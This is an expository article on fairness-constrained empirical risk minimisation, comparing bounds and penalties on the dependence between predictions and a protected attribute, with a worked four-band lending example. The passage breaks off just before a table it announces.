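# Relaxed fairness in empirical risk minimisation: bounding or penalising the dependence between predictions and a protected attribute

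## Prediction, protected attributes and the requirement of independence

Relaxed fairness in empirical risk minimisation is a family of methods for training a predictive model to make few errors while its predictions depend only weakly on a protected attribute. A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as sex or race, on which decisions should not depend. These supervised machine learning methods have their standard applications in lending, hiring, medicine and criminal justice. Complete independence from the attribute is easy to define but often reduces accuracy, because the model has to give up information that helps it predict. Researchers therefore allow a limited amount of dependence, which they bound or penalise during training. Much of the technical work lies in measuring the dependence and in optimising the model under the chosen measure.

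### Learning from past cases

A supervised learning algorithm starts from n past cases. Case i has features Xᵢ (income, say, or payment history) and a known outcome Yᵢ. The algorithm searches a class F of functions for one that predicts outcomes well, where a loss ℓ(Y, f(X)) records how bad the prediction f(X) is when the truth is Y. The average loss on the past cases is the empirical risk:

R(f) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(Yᵢ, f(Xᵢ))

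Empirical risk minimisation means choosing the f in F with the smallest R(f). *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory* (Vapnik, 1991) sets it out as one of two general principles of learning. For a yes/no outcome, f is usually a score, and the decision Ŷ is 1 when the score passes a threshold and 0 otherwise. If the loss is 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one, R(f) is the share of cases the model gets wrong.

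The goal is a low loss on new cases. For a well-chosen class F, theory guarantees that the trained model does almost as well on them as the best function in the class. Del Barrio, Gordaliza and Loubes (2020), in *Review of Mathematical frameworks for Fairness in Machine Learning*, conclude from this guarantee that a model that faithfully reproduces the patterns in its sample also reproduces the bias in them.

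### A lender with 200 applicants

In a small example, a lender has 100 applicants from each of two groups, A and B, which are the values of the protected attribute S. A credit score sorts the applicants into four bands, and everyone in a band has the same probability of repaying (Y = 1), regardless of group.

| Band | Probability of repaying | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 40 | 10 |
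| 2 | 0.7 | 30 | 20 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 20 | 30 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 10 | 40 |

If a person repays with probability p, approving them is a mistake with probability 1 − p and refusing them is a mistake with probability p. The most accurate rule therefore approves everyone whose p exceeds one half, here bands 1 and 2. The lender can expect 5 bad loans in band 1 and 15 in band 2, and can expect to refuse 20 people in band 3 and 5 in band 4 who would have repaid. That is 45 expected mistakes in 200 decisions, an error rate of 22.5%.

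This counts a bad loan and a lost customer as equally costly, which no real lender would do. *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) handles unequal costs with a parameter α that moves the cut-off from one half to α. The example keeps one half for simplicity.

| Under the most accurate rule | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate (share approved) | 70% | 30% |
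| Base rate (share who repay) | 66% | 39% |
| True positive rate (share approved among those who repay) | 0.86 | 0.59 |
| False positive rate (share approved among those who default) | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| Expected error | 22% | 23% |

The rule is about equally accurate in the two groups, but the selection rates differ by 0.40. Their ratio is 0.43, far below the 0.8 threshold of the "four-fifths rule" in American employment practice.

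### Why leaving out the attribute fails

The obvious remedy is to delete S from the inputs. The Stanford MSE 125 course text *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* presents this as the folk theory of fair machine learning, according to which a model without a race column cannot discriminate by race.

The loan example refutes the folk theory. The lender's rule uses only the band, so withholding S changes no decision. Within a band the two groups repay at the same rate, so knowing S would not improve any prediction. The gap of 0.40 arises because the band carries information about the group. In band 1, 40 of the 50 people belong to A, and in band 4, 40 of the 50 belong to B.

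Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call such ways of recovering a protected attribute from other features "redundant encodings". Common examples in lending are ZIP codes, surnames and occupations, according to *Now You See Me Now You Don't* by Sharma (2026), who works at the online lender Upstart. A single feature can reveal gender, such as a name on a résumé, but so can many features combined, such as a browsing history in which no one visit reveals much, an example from *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025).

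A feature can reveal more about group membership at some values than at others. Sharma proposes judging a feature by its most revealing region, comparing the odds of group membership there with the odds in the whole population. In the loan example, the odds that an applicant belongs to B are 1 to 1 overall and 4 to 1 in band 4, a fourfold increase. An average over all values can miss this kind of concentration. For example, a feature that is 1 for a few people from one group and 0 for everybody else reveals little about group membership on average, but it reveals the group of those few people with certainty.

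The largest selection-rate gap that any yes/no rule can produce equals the total variation distance between the two groups' feature distributions. This follows from a result that del Barrio and colleagues state about guessing S from X. With four bands, that distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in the groups' shares, or ½(0.3 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.3) = 0.40. The lender's rule is the most accurate one that can be built on these bands, and it also produces this maximum gap.

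Deleting the proxies as well removes the gap. According to Sharma, practitioners typically delete the features they have flagged, with some loss of predictive performance. Here all predictive performance is lost, because without the band the lender's best policy is to approve everyone, which equalises the selection rates at 100% and raises the error to 47.5%.

A lender who wants less dependence and a useful model has to measure the dependence, and needs data on S to do so. Song and colleagues distinguish the attribute-aware setting, where S is available both in training and when the model makes a decision, from the attribute-blind setting, where it is available only in training. The attribute-blind setting matters in regulated fields because American anti-discrimination law treats the use of a protected attribute in a decision as a wrong in itself ("disparate treatment"), separate from the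 harm of unequal results ("disparate impact"). *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues, 2026) reports that working around this restriction by guessing S at decision time and correcting as if the guess were the truth generally fails to make the predictions fair.

### Independence, outright or given the outcome

Demographic parity, also known as statistical parity, is the plainest requirement. The decision must be statistically independent of the attribute, Ŷ ⊥ S, which for two groups and a yes/no decision means

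P(Ŷ = 1 | S = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | S = B).

In the example, the two sides are 0.70 and 0.30. The condition applies to decisions at one threshold, so a lender who satisfies it could violate it by later moving the threshold. Oneto and Chiappa (2020), in *Fairness in Machine Learning*, describe a stricter version, strong demographic parity, which requires the score f to have the same distribution in both groups, so that parity holds at every threshold.

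Hardt and colleagues think demographic parity is seriously flawed, for two reasons. First, a lender could satisfy it by choosing applicants carefully in group A and carelessly in group B, as long as it approved the same percentage of each. This can happen without malice if the lender has too little training data on B. Second, demographic parity rules out even a perfect predictor whenever base rates differ. A lender who knew exactly who would repay would approve 66 people from A and 39 from B, violating parity because the approval rates differ by 0.27.

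Their alternative is to require independence only among people with the same outcome, Ŷ ⊥ S | Y. This is equalised odds. For yes/no decisions it says that the groups have equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates. Equal opportunity is the weaker demand that only the true positive rates agree:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, S = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, S = B).

In lending, this means that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan whichever group they belong to, while the chance for those who would default may differ between groups. The most accurate rule in the example fails this test too, because people who would repay have a 0.86 chance of a loan in one group and 0.59 in the other. A perfect predictor always passes both tests.

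Whether that last property is desirable, and so whether it makes sense to condition on Y, depends on how far one trusts Y. Oneto and Chiappa discuss COMPAS, a risk-assessment tool for defendants awaiting trial in Broward County, Florida. The news organisation ProPublica found that its false positive rate was 44.9% for black defendants and 23.5% for white ones, which clearly violates equalised odds. But Oneto and Chiappa doubt that equalised odds was the right test. Police attention is uneven across neighbourhoods, and the recorded outcomes reflect this. A model that predicted those records perfectly would satisfy equalised odds but still pass on the unfair influence of uneven policing.

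One might hope to avoid the choice by imposing both conditions. That is impossible in any case of interest, and the proof takes two lines. Write p_A and p_B for the base rates, and suppose equalised odds holds, so that both groups share a true positive rate t and a false positive rate u. Then

P(Ŷ = 1 | S = s) = p_s · t + (1 − p_s) · u for each group s, and so

P(Ŷ = 1 | S = A) − P(Ŷ = 1 | S = B) = (p_A − p_B)(t − u).

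The difference is zero only if the base rates are equal or t = u. If t = u, people who would repay get loans at the same rate as people who would not, so the decision carries no information about repayment. In the loan example p_A − p_B is 0.27, so an equalised-odds rule with t = 0.80 and u = 0.35 has a selection-rate gap of about 0.12. The gap widens as the rule becomes more informative.

This argument does not apply to equal opportunity, which allows false positive rates to differ between groups. But if t is 0.80 in both groups and u is 0.35 in group A, equal selection rates require a false positive rate of 0.55 in group B. The lender would then be lending to more than half of the people in B who cannot repay.

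### The relaxed problem

Exact independence is always achievable, since approving everyone satisfies all of these conditions, but a useful rule must also perform well. Del Barrio and colleagues define the "price for fairness" as the lowest risk among functions that meet the condition, minus the lowest risk in the whole class. They argue that weakening the condition is natural when this price is too high, and they name health care and criminal justice as fields where a loss of performance has serious consequences. Generali Lince and colleagues likewise say that exact demographic parity is often too rigid.

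There is also a statistical reason to relax the requirement, which would hold even if exact parity did not reduce accuracy. Song and colleagues point out that no one can guarantee exact parity from finite data. If a rule approves exactly half of each population, the selection rates in random samples of 100 people per group will typically differ by about seven percentage points by chance alone, so nobody could verify that a requirement of zero difference had been met.

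A developer can intervene at three points. Pre-processing alters the training data, for instance by reweighting cases or transforming features, so that an ordinary algorithm trained on them picks up less about S. Post-processing adjusts a finished model, for instance by setting a separate threshold for each group, and requires no retraining. In-processing, which includes relaxed empirical risk minimisation, builds the requirement into training itself. It is also the most studied of the three. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier survey with 212 publications on in-processing, 123 on pre-processing and 56 on post-processing. The main drawback of in-processing is that it requires control over how the model is trained, which a bank that buys its scores from a vendor does not have.

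Let δ(f) be a dependence measure, a number that is zero when the chosen independence condition holds and grows as the violation gets worse. del Barrio and colleagues sort most of the literature into two forms. The first bounds the dependence:

minimise R(f) over f in F, subject to δ(f) ≤ ε.

The second adds it to the objective as a penalty:

minimise R(f) + λ δ(f) over f in F.

Here ε is the largest dependence the developer will accept, and λ is the penalty for each unit of dependence. With λ = 0 or a very large ε, the problem reduces to ordinary training. With ε = 0, or as λ grows without limit, it approaches exact independence. The two forms are closely related but do not always lead to the same classifier.

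The result then depends on the choice of δ. For demographic parity, the simplest choice is the absolute gap in selection rates, which is 0.40 for the lender's rule. For equal opportunity, it is the gap in true positive rates, which is 0.27. Song and colleagues, building on earlier work by Menon and Williamson, use a formulation in which each decision can be read as a guess about the applicant's group, with "approved" meaning A and "refused" meaning B. For the lender's rule, these guesses are correct for 140 of the 200 applicants, or 70%. Under equal selection rates, half would be correct, which is no better than chance. The training objective penalises errors in predicting repayment and rewards errors in guessing the group.

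Gaps of this kind are easy to interpret but hard to optimise, because they count yes/no decisions and so jump whenever an applicant crosses the threshold. Many methods replace them with something smoother, such as a condition on average scores. The substitute can be weaker than independence, in which case δ may be zero while the decisions still differ by group.

If δ is the selection-rate gap, a bound of 0.40 or more does not change the lender's most accurate rule. Under a tighter bound, the lender must refuse some applicants who would probably repay or approve some who probably would not, and the error rises above 22.5%. With the penalty, the objective is 0.225 + 0.40λ for the most accurate rule and 0.475 for approving everyone, so even approving everyone gives a lower objective once λ exceeds 0.625.

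## A bound or a penalty: two ways to relax the requirement

A lender who wants a smaller selection-rate gap δ(f) can bound it, by minimising R(f) subject to δ(f) ≤ ε, or penalise it, by minimising R(f) + λδ(f). Researchers often treat the choice as a matter of convenience. For example, Song and colleagues use the penalised form, citing an equivalence between the two that goes back to Menon and Williamson. That equivalence holds only under certain conditions, and when they fail, some levels of fairness can't be reached with any penalty weight λ.

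The Lagrangian connects the two forms. It is the error plus λ times the amount by which the dependence exceeds the bound:

L(f, λ) = R(f) + λ (δ(f) − ε), with λ ≥ 0.

For a fixed λ, the term λε is a constant, so the model that minimises L also minimises the penalised objective. We still need to determine whether that model also solves the bounded problem.

### From a penalty to a bound

Suppose f minimises R + λδ, and let ε be the dependence that f turns out to have. Take any other model g in F that respects this bound, so that δ(g) ≤ δ(f). Then

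R(f) + λδ(f) ≤ R(g) + λδ(g) ≤ R(g) + λδ(f),

and therefore R(f) ≤ R(g). No model within the bound is more accurate than f, so every penalised solution solves some bounded problem.

The proof assumes nothing about R, δ or F. *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources*, an operations research paper, applies multipliers to arbitrary functions over any set. It calls the method "fail-safe" because any solution the method finds is a true one, but the method is not guaranteed to find a solution to every problem.

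Raising λ can never increase the dependence of an exact solution. If f is optimal at one weight and f′ at a higher weight, adding the two optimality inequalities gives δ(f′) ≤ δ(f).

### From a bound to a penalty

Let v(ε) be the lowest error possible under the bound ε. As ε varies, v traces the accuracy–fairness frontier. If R and δ are convex functions and F is a convex set, v is also convex. This is because averaging the best models under two different bounds gives a model in F with at most their average dependence and at most their average error. The frontier between any two of its points therefore cannot lie above the straight line joining them.

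At each interior point of a convex curve there is a straight line that touches the curve and never rises above it. Let −λ be the slope of that line at ε. Then for every f in F,

R(f) ≥ v(δ(f)) ≥ v(ε) − λ (δ(f) − ε),

which rearranges to R(f) + λδ(f) ≥ v(ε) + λε. The solution of the bounded problem attains this minimum, so it also solves the penalised problem with this λ. *Lagrangian Methods for Constrained Optimization*, a teaching text, proves the general theorem by the same route.

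Convexity alone does not guarantee a finite λ at the edge of the curve, where the touching line may be vertical. Slater's condition, the usual safeguard, requires some model in F to have dependence strictly below ε. The condition can never hold for exact parity (ε = 0) because δ is never negative, so a finite λ may or may not achieve exact parity. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, model a bank that pays a penalty for unequal lending rates. Its best policy moves from pure profit maximisation at λ = 0 to equal rates as λ grows without limit.

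Some fair training problems are convex. In *Fairness Constraints*, Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2017) train logistic regression and support vector machines under a bound on a covariance. Both the loss and the constraint are convex in the model's parameters, and they note that the problem can be rewritten with a penalty instead. A gap measured by counting yes/no decisions is not convex in a model's parameters, and neither is the training loss of a neural network.

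### Two gaps that no penalty reaches

The loan example shows what goes wrong. If the lender may not use S and must treat everyone in a band alike, it makes one yes/no choice for each of the four bands, so there are 16 possible rules. The table gives the most accurate rule at each gap, with the value of its penalised objective at three penalty weights.

| Gap | Bands approved | Error | Objective at λ = 0.4 | λ = 0.6 | λ = 0.7 |
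|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 1, 2 | 22.5% | 0.385 | 0.465 | 0.505 |
| 0.30 | 1, 2, 3 | 27.5% | 0.395 | 0.455 | 0.485 |
| 0.20 | 1, 3 | 37.5% | 0.455 | 0.495 | 0.515 |
| 0.10 | 1, 2, 4 | 42.5% | 0.465 | 0.485 | 0.495 |
| 0 | all | 47.5% | 0.475 | 0.475 | 0.475 |

Any row of the table can be obtained by choosing a suitable bound. With a penalty of weight λ, the best rule has a gap of 0.40 until λ = 0.5, 0.30 until λ = 2/3, and zero above that. The error rises from 27.5% to 47.5% as λ crosses 2/3, and no value of λ produces a gap of 0.20 or 0.10.

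A plot with the gap on the horizontal axis and the error on the vertical axis shows why. The five rules run from the upper left (no gap, 47.5%) to the lower right (0.40, 22.5%). Their lower convex hull is the shape of a string pulled tight underneath them. It touches the rules at gaps of 0, 0.30 and 0.40 and passes below the other two, at 34.2% where the gap is 0.20 and at 40.8% where it is 0.10. Points with the same penalised objective lie on a line of slope −λ, so minimising the objective means finding the lowest such line that touches a rule. That line can only touch rules on the hull. *A Note on the Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Solution* establishes the corresponding result for yes/no planning problems, where multipliers can produce an optimal solution only if it is a corner of the relevant convex set.

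The same failure can occur in smooth problems. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) gives the example of minimising cos x for x between 0 and π/2, subject to sin x ≤ ε. The solution is x = arcsin ε. Adding c·sin x to the objective instead puts the minimum at π/2 for every c below 1, which violates the bound, and at 0 for every c above 1, which satisfies the bound but makes cos x as large as possible. The trade-off curve is a quarter circle that bulges away from the origin, so only its two ends lie on the lower boundary of its convex hull.

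In the loan example, if the lender approves bands 1 to 3 and a randomly chosen third of band 4, the selection-rate gap is 0.20 and the expected error is 34.2%. Without a lottery, the best rule with a gap of at most 0.20 has an error of 37.5%. The lottery is a mixture of approving bands 1 to 3 and approving everyone. At λ = 2/3, both of those rules and every mixture of them are penalised solutions, so solving the penalised problem need not give a gap of 0.20.

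This affects how to read published frontiers. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025) follows the common practice of training many models with different λ and drawing the frontier as the lower convex hull of the results. The straight segments of such a curve represent lotteries between trained models. A developer who wants one deterministic model may find none that achieves the error and gap shown there, just as the lender finds no single rule with an error of 34.2% at a gap of 0.20.

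The form of the penalty also matters. A bound of 0.20 on the gap is the same as a bound of 0.04 on its square, but penalising the square instead of the gap changes which rules can be selected. In the loan example, a squared penalty with a weight between 1.875 and 5 gives the rule with a gap of 0.10, but there is still no weight that gives the rule with a gap of 0.20. Penalising only the excess over the bound, with λ·max(0, δ(f) − 0.20), gives that rule for any λ above 1. Ramirez and colleagues exempt such penalties from their criticism because they keep the bound in the problem.

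A penalty on the signed gap, A's selection rate minus B's, carries a different risk, because it can reverse the gap instead of closing it. The formulation that Song and colleagues use carries the same risk, because it rewards errors in guessing the applicant's group even after the guesses have become worse than chance. In the loan example, the signed penalty at weights just above 2/3 leads the lender to approve bands 2, 3 and 4. The gap is again 0.30, but now in favour of B, and the error is 67.5%.

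### λ as a price

Where the frontier is smooth, the weight λ equals −v′(ε), the reduction in error per unit of extra dependence. Economists call such a quantity a shadow price; an example is the most a firm would pay for one more unit of a scarce material. With lotteries allowed, the lender's shadow price at ε = 0.20 is 2/3, so raising the bound to 0.21 would reduce error by two-thirds of a percentage point, or about 1.3 mistakes in 200 decisions. Between 0.30 and 0.40 the shadow price is 0.5, and above 0.40 it is zero because the bound no longer restricts the choice of rule. The frontier has a kink at 0.30, where every λ from 0.5 to 2/3 makes the same rule optimal.

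The bound and the penalty respond differently to new data. If next year's applicants have different incomes, a lender who keeps the same ε still limits the gap to ε but accepts whatever error results, whereas one who keeps the same λ still trades error against the gap at the same rate but lets the gap change. That rate also depends on the units of the loss. If the lender trains with a logistic loss instead of the error rate, λ = 0.6 no longer means 0.6 points of error for each point of gap, but ε = 0.20 still sets the same limit on the gap.

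### The case for bounds

Legal and regulatory requirements usually set a level, as the four-fifths rule does. Of the lender's 16 rules, the most accurate one that meets this requirement approves bands 1, 2 and 4, with an error of 42.5%. Penalising the gap never selects this rule, whatever the penalty's weight. The only compliant rule it can select is to approve everyone, which makes ten more expected mistakes in 200 decisions.

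Even where a suitable penalty weight exists, finding it can take several training runs. When Ramirez and colleagues wanted to remove half of a network's parameters, their search over penalty weights took seven full training runs, while a constrained method can do it in one. In another experiment, they required a classifier's average predicted probability for one class to be at least 70%. They tried 20 penalty weights across six orders of magnitude, and none came within a percentage point of the target. The closest weight that satisfied the requirement gave 74% accuracy, against 84% for the constrained method. They acknowledge that a finer search might have found a good weight, so the experiment shows only that such a weight is hard to find.

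Their constrained method is itself a penalty whose weight moves during training. After each step the algorithm updates

λ ← max(0, λ + η (δ(f) − ε)),

where η is a step size. The weight rises while the model violates the bound and falls once there is slack. This added about 5% to the training time in one test and under 2% in another. It is no cure for a badly shaped frontier, however. In the loan example with ε = 0.20, λ would hover around 2/3 while the rule swung between a gap of 0.30 and no gap. On the cosine problem the plain updates fail to converge too, and Ramirez and colleagues had to damp them to reach the right answer.

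Khatti, Robinson and Curtis (2025), in *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates*, compare the two forms directly on fairness. They used the Adult data, with gender as the protected attribute, and the Law School data, with race. When they bounded the ratio of selection rates, the trained models' ratios came very close to the bound, provided the smooth approximation of the yes/no step was steep enough. When they penalised the squared gap, the penalty's weight had a nonlinear effect, and on the Law School data increasing it did not always reduce unfairness.

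An exact minimiser could not behave like that, because its penalised quantity never rises as λ increases. Khatti and colleagues attribute this behaviour to the optimisation, which becomes harder as the penalty grows. Their comparison is slightly uneven, because the penalty acted on a squared difference and the bound on a ratio. They also found bounds easier to combine, since each measure has its own limit and doesn't need to be weighted against the others. However, adding a second fairness constraint on the Adult data lowered training accuracy from 81.4% to 75.7%.

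Abrupt jumps like the lender's at λ = 2/3 also occur in practice. In the loan-default experiments of *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* (2026), small increases in λ often produced a model that predicted default for everyone or for no one. This happened with both squared and absolute penalties. The violation also often differed widely between validation and test data.

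Ramirez and colleagues also argue from accountability, and this argument would hold even if tuning took no effort. An auditor can check whether a model meets a stated bound. Lowering a penalty weight relaxes the requirement just as raising a bound does, but it looks like routine tuning. A developer can measure and publish the gap under either form, but only a bound commits the developer to a number beforehand.

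### The case for penalties

Penalties are popular mainly because they are easy to use. The developer adds one term to the loss and trains as before, with the same optimiser and almost the same amount of computation per step. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge this, and they recommend penalties where fairness is a preference to weigh against other goals and no threshold separates acceptable from unacceptable. For a bank that wants less disparity but has no particular level in mind, choosing an exact ε would be false precision.

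Another advantage of a penalty is that it always allows some compromise, whereas bounds can contradict one another. If the lender demands a gap of at most 0.10 and an error of at most 40%, none of the 16 rules qualifies, and even a lottery only gets the error down to 40.8%. A constrained algorithm then has no solution to return, and its multiplier keeps growing, which Ramirez and colleagues consider a useful warning.

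Large models pose a further difficulty because they are trained on small random batches. With 32 people from each group and selection rates near one half, the gap measured in a batch has a standard deviation of 0.125 from chance alone. With a penalty, this noise enters the gradient, just as noise in the ordinary loss does. A constrained method must also use the noisy measurement to determine whether the model violates a bound of, say, 0.05. *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks* (Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the available algorithms and found only three that handle inequality constraints estimated from samples, none with guarantees for the general problem that neural networks pose.

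The experiments by Ramirez and colleagues are more favourable to penalties than their arguments would suggest. They predicted income from census data for Virginia, with marital status as the protected attribute, and limited how far each of five groups' losses could differ from the average. A penalty with a tuned weight of 0.4 performed comparably to three constrained algorithms, although it eventually broke the limit for one group on test data. Finding that weight took considerable preliminary work, and the results were sensitive to it. The constrained algorithms were less sensitive to their settings, so the main practical difference was the effort of tuning.

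In the simulations in *Penalized Fair Regression for Multiple Groups in Chronic Kidney Disease* (2025), a penalised estimator had a better accuracy–fairness frontier than a constrained method, and its results varied less in two of the settings. Simulations built to test a new estimator are modest evidence, but these show that a better formulation does not always produce a better trained model.

*Fairness-informed Pareto Optimization* (2026) objects to penalties for a different reason, which is that they can produce models that could be improved for some group without harming any other. In the loan example, approving everyone raises the error in both groups, from 22% to 34% in group A and from 23% to 61% in group B. Bounds can produce the same models, since every penalised solution also solves a bounded problem. The objection is therefore to the measure of dependence, and it is weaker when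 people care more about receiving loans than about accurate predictions.

Neither form lets a developer change the fairness level after training. Sakata and Fukuchi (2026) point out in *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* that a new ε or λ normally means retraining. If a regulator tightens its rules, retraining a large model to comply can be prohibitively expensive.

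### Budgets for accuracy and targets relative to the start

A developer may know how much accuracy it can afford to lose without knowing what gap to aim for. Zafar and colleagues turn the bounded problem around for this case:

minimise δ(f) over f in F, subject to R(f) ≤ (1 + γ) R(f*),

where f* is the model trained without any fairness requirement and γ is the share of extra loss allowed. They connect this to the "business necessity" clause in American law, under which an employer may justify some disparate impact by its performance needs but must cause as little of it as those needs permit. With γ = 0, the problem selects the fairest among equally accurate models.

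In the loan example, a budget of γ = 0.25 allows an error of 28.1% and leads to a gap of 0.30. Raising γ to 0.7 reduces the gap to 0.20, and raising it to 0.9 reduces the gap to 0.10. Varying the budget traces the same frontier as varying the bound, but limits the error instead of the gap, so it also finds the rules that a penalty misses. Zafar and colleagues go further and limit the loss for individual people, so that nobody the original model approved is refused. In the example, this excludes the rule with a gap of 0.20, because it refuses band 2.

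Liu and colleagues propose a budget with a different objective, in which the bank accepts a limited loss of profit to raise the disadvantaged group's average credit score as much as possible. The problem no longer involves the other group's lending rate. The approach avoids lending to people whom a default would hurt, but it requires a good model of how loans change scores.

The limit can also be a fraction of the unfairness that was there to begin with. Chzhen and Schreuder (2020), in *A Minimax Framework for Quantifying Risk-Fairness Trade-off in Regression*, study numerical predictions, such as salaries, and require

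U(f) ≤ α U(f*), with α between 0 and 1.

Here U measures the squared distance of the groups' prediction distributions from a common average distribution, and f* is the best unrestricted predictor. The best predictor under this limit is a weighted average of f* and the best exactly fair predictor, with weight √α on f*. Its extra squared error is (1 − √α)² times that of the exactly fair predictor. Halving the unfairness (α = 1/2) therefore adds only about 8.6% as much error as removing it.

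That figure makes the relaxation look more effective than it is, because U is a squared distance and halving it shrinks the distance itself by only 29%. Halving the distance requires α = 1/4, which adds 25% as much loss as exact parity. The formula also doesn't apply to yes/no decisions. When the lender halves the gap from 0.40 to 0.20, a single rule adds 60% of the loss that exact parity would add, and a lottery adds 47%.

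Their formula also gives a case in which no finite penalty weight achieves exact parity. The error curve becomes vertical as α approaches zero, and minimising the squared error plus λU leaves a fraction 1/(1 + λ)² of the original unfairness. A weight of 1 leaves a quarter of it, and a weight of 9 leaves 1%.

Chzhen and Schreuder prefer α because a percentage of the original unfairness is easier to interpret than an abstract ε. This is persuasive for statistical distances between whole distributions. The advantage is small for a selection-rate gap, which is already in percentage points. A relative target is also more lenient when the initial unfairness is greater. With α = 1/2, a lender that starts with a gap of 0.40 may keep a gap of 0.20, while a competitor that starts at 0.10 must get down to 0.05.

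## The most accurate classifier at each level of fairness

In the last section, halving the selection-rate gap greatly reduced the lender's accuracy, but every rule considered there ignored S and treated all applicants in a band alike. To separate the loss due to the fairness requirement from the loss due to withholding S, suppose that the lender knows the true probabilities and may use any rule, including one that uses S or selects applicants by lottery. The most accurate rule under a bound on the gap then has an explicit formula.

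### A price on guessing the group

Let η(x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x) be the probability that an applicant with features x repays. Approving this applicant instead of refusing them changes the expected number of mistakes by 1 − 2η(x), which is negative when η(x) is above one half, so the usual cut-off is one half.

*The cost of fairness in classification* (Menon and Williamson, 2017) showed that a fairness bound can be written in the same form as the error. Suppose each decision is again read as a guess about the person's group, with approval meaning A and refusal meaning B. The wrong guesses are then the refusals in A and the approvals in B, and the average of those two error rates is (1 − gap)/2. Keeping the gap at or below ε therefore requires this average to be at least (1 − ε)/2.

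A bound on the ratio of selection rates works the same way, except that the two kinds of wrong guess have different weights. If B's selection rate must be at least τ times A's, the error rate in A gets weight τ/(1 + τ), the error rate in B gets weight 1/(1 + τ), and the weighted sum must be at least τ/(1 + τ). Under the four-fifths rule, the weights are 4/9 for A and 5/9 for B.

Both the error and the gap are now averages over applicants. If h(x) is the probability that the rule approves someone with features x, the gap is

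E[h(X) (P(S = A | X) − P(S = A))] / (P(S = A) P(S = B)).

The Lagrangian is also an average over applicants, so the lender can minimise it one applicant at a time. The optimal rule approves when

η(x) − 1/2 − λ (P(S = A | x) − P(S = A)) > 0.

The term η(x) − 1/2 measures how strongly accuracy alone favours approval. The bracket measures how much more likely than average the applicant is to belong to A. It is positive for features more common in A, where an approval widens the gap, and negative for features more common in B, where an approval narrows it. The weight λ here applies to the bracket rather than to the gap itself, so its scale differs from that of the earlier penalty weight. With two groups of equal size, λ is twice the earlier weight.

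For a ratio, a larger number replaces P(S = A) in the formula. In the loan example, that number is 5/9 under the four-fifths rule. Approving applicants whose features are slightly more common in A can then help a lender comply, because approving more people in both groups moves the ratio towards one even when the difference stays the same.

If the unrestricted rule already meets the bound, λ is zero and that rule remains optimal, as *Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness* (2022) sets out. When the expression is exactly zero for some applicants, either decision is optimal for them, and the lender can decide by lottery to meet the bound exactly. Such ties hardly matter when the score is finely graded, but when it has only four bands, every point on the frontier between its corners comes from such a lottery.

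### Separate thresholds when S is available

If the rule may use S, the probability P(S = A | x) is simply 1 or 0, and the formula reduces to one threshold for each group:

approve a member of A if η(x, A) > 1/2 + λ P(S = B),
approve a member of B if η(x, B) > 1/2 − λ P(S = A).

*Fairness guarantee in multi-class classification* (2021) derives an equivalent form in which each group's shift is inversely proportional to its size. With a 90% majority, the minority's threshold moves nine times as far as the majority's. One extra approval changes a small group's selection rate much more than a large group's, so approving a riskier applicant is more worthwhile in the small group.

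In the loan example, the threshold is 1/2 + λ/2 for A and 1/2 − λ/2 for B. As λ rises from zero, the first decisions to change are those for the 30 members of B in band 3, whose probability of repaying is 0.4. Approving each of them adds 0.2 expected mistakes. Once the lender has approved all 30, B's selection rate is 60%, the gap is 0.10 and the error is 25.5%. The change that adds the next fewest mistakes is refusing members of A in band 2, which adds 0.4 expected mistakes per person. Refusing 10 of those 30 by lottery brings both selection rates to 60%, with an error of 27.5%.

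| Gap | Error with S | Error without S, no lottery | Error without S, with lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 22.5% | 22.5% | 22.5% |
| 0.30 | 23.5% | 27.5% | 27.5% |
| 0.20 | 24.5% | 37.5% | 34.2% |
| 0.10 | 25.5% | 42.5% | 40.8% |
| 0 | 27.5% | 47.5% | 47.5% |

Exact parity adds 5 percentage points to the error when the lender may use S and 25 when it may not, so 20 of those 25 points come from not using S. Meeting the four-fifths rule also adds little error if the lender may use S. Approving 26 of B's 30 applicants in band 3 gives selection rates of 70% and 56% and an error of 25.1%. The best rule that meets the four-fifths rule without using S, with a lottery allowed, has an error of 35.0%.

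### Equal opportunity

Under equal opportunity only people who would repay count towards the gap. An approval therefore affects the gap in proportion to η(x), and the correction multiplies η(x) instead of being added to it. The blind rule approves when

η(x) · [1 − (λ / P(Y = 1)) · (P(S = A | x, Y = 1) − P(S = A | Y = 1))] − 1/2 > 0.

The inner difference is between the share of A among would-be repayers with these features and the share of A among all would-be repayers. The division by P(Y = 1) arises because the true positive rates are averages over repayers only. If S is available, the rule again reduces to a constant threshold for each group, as Song and colleagues show when they restate the optimal rules for both criteria.

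The multiplicative correction barely helps an applicant who almost certainly won't repay, whereas the additive correction for demographic parity can lift such an applicant over the threshold.

In the loan example, group A supplies 66 of the 105 expected repayers, or 63%, but its share in band 2 is 60%. Approving band 2 therefore widens the gap in selection rates but narrows the gap in true positive rates. With S, the lender reaches exact equal opportunity by approving about 27 of the 30 members of B in band 3, at an error of 25.2%. Without S, the most accurate way to reach it is to approve bands 2 and 3 and refuse 28% of band 1 by lottery, at an error of 33.1%. This raises error far less than blind demographic parity does, but the lender still turns away some of its best applicants.

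### Why a blind rule refuses the strongest applicants

Demographic parity without S makes the problem starker. The table applies the blind formula to the four bands.

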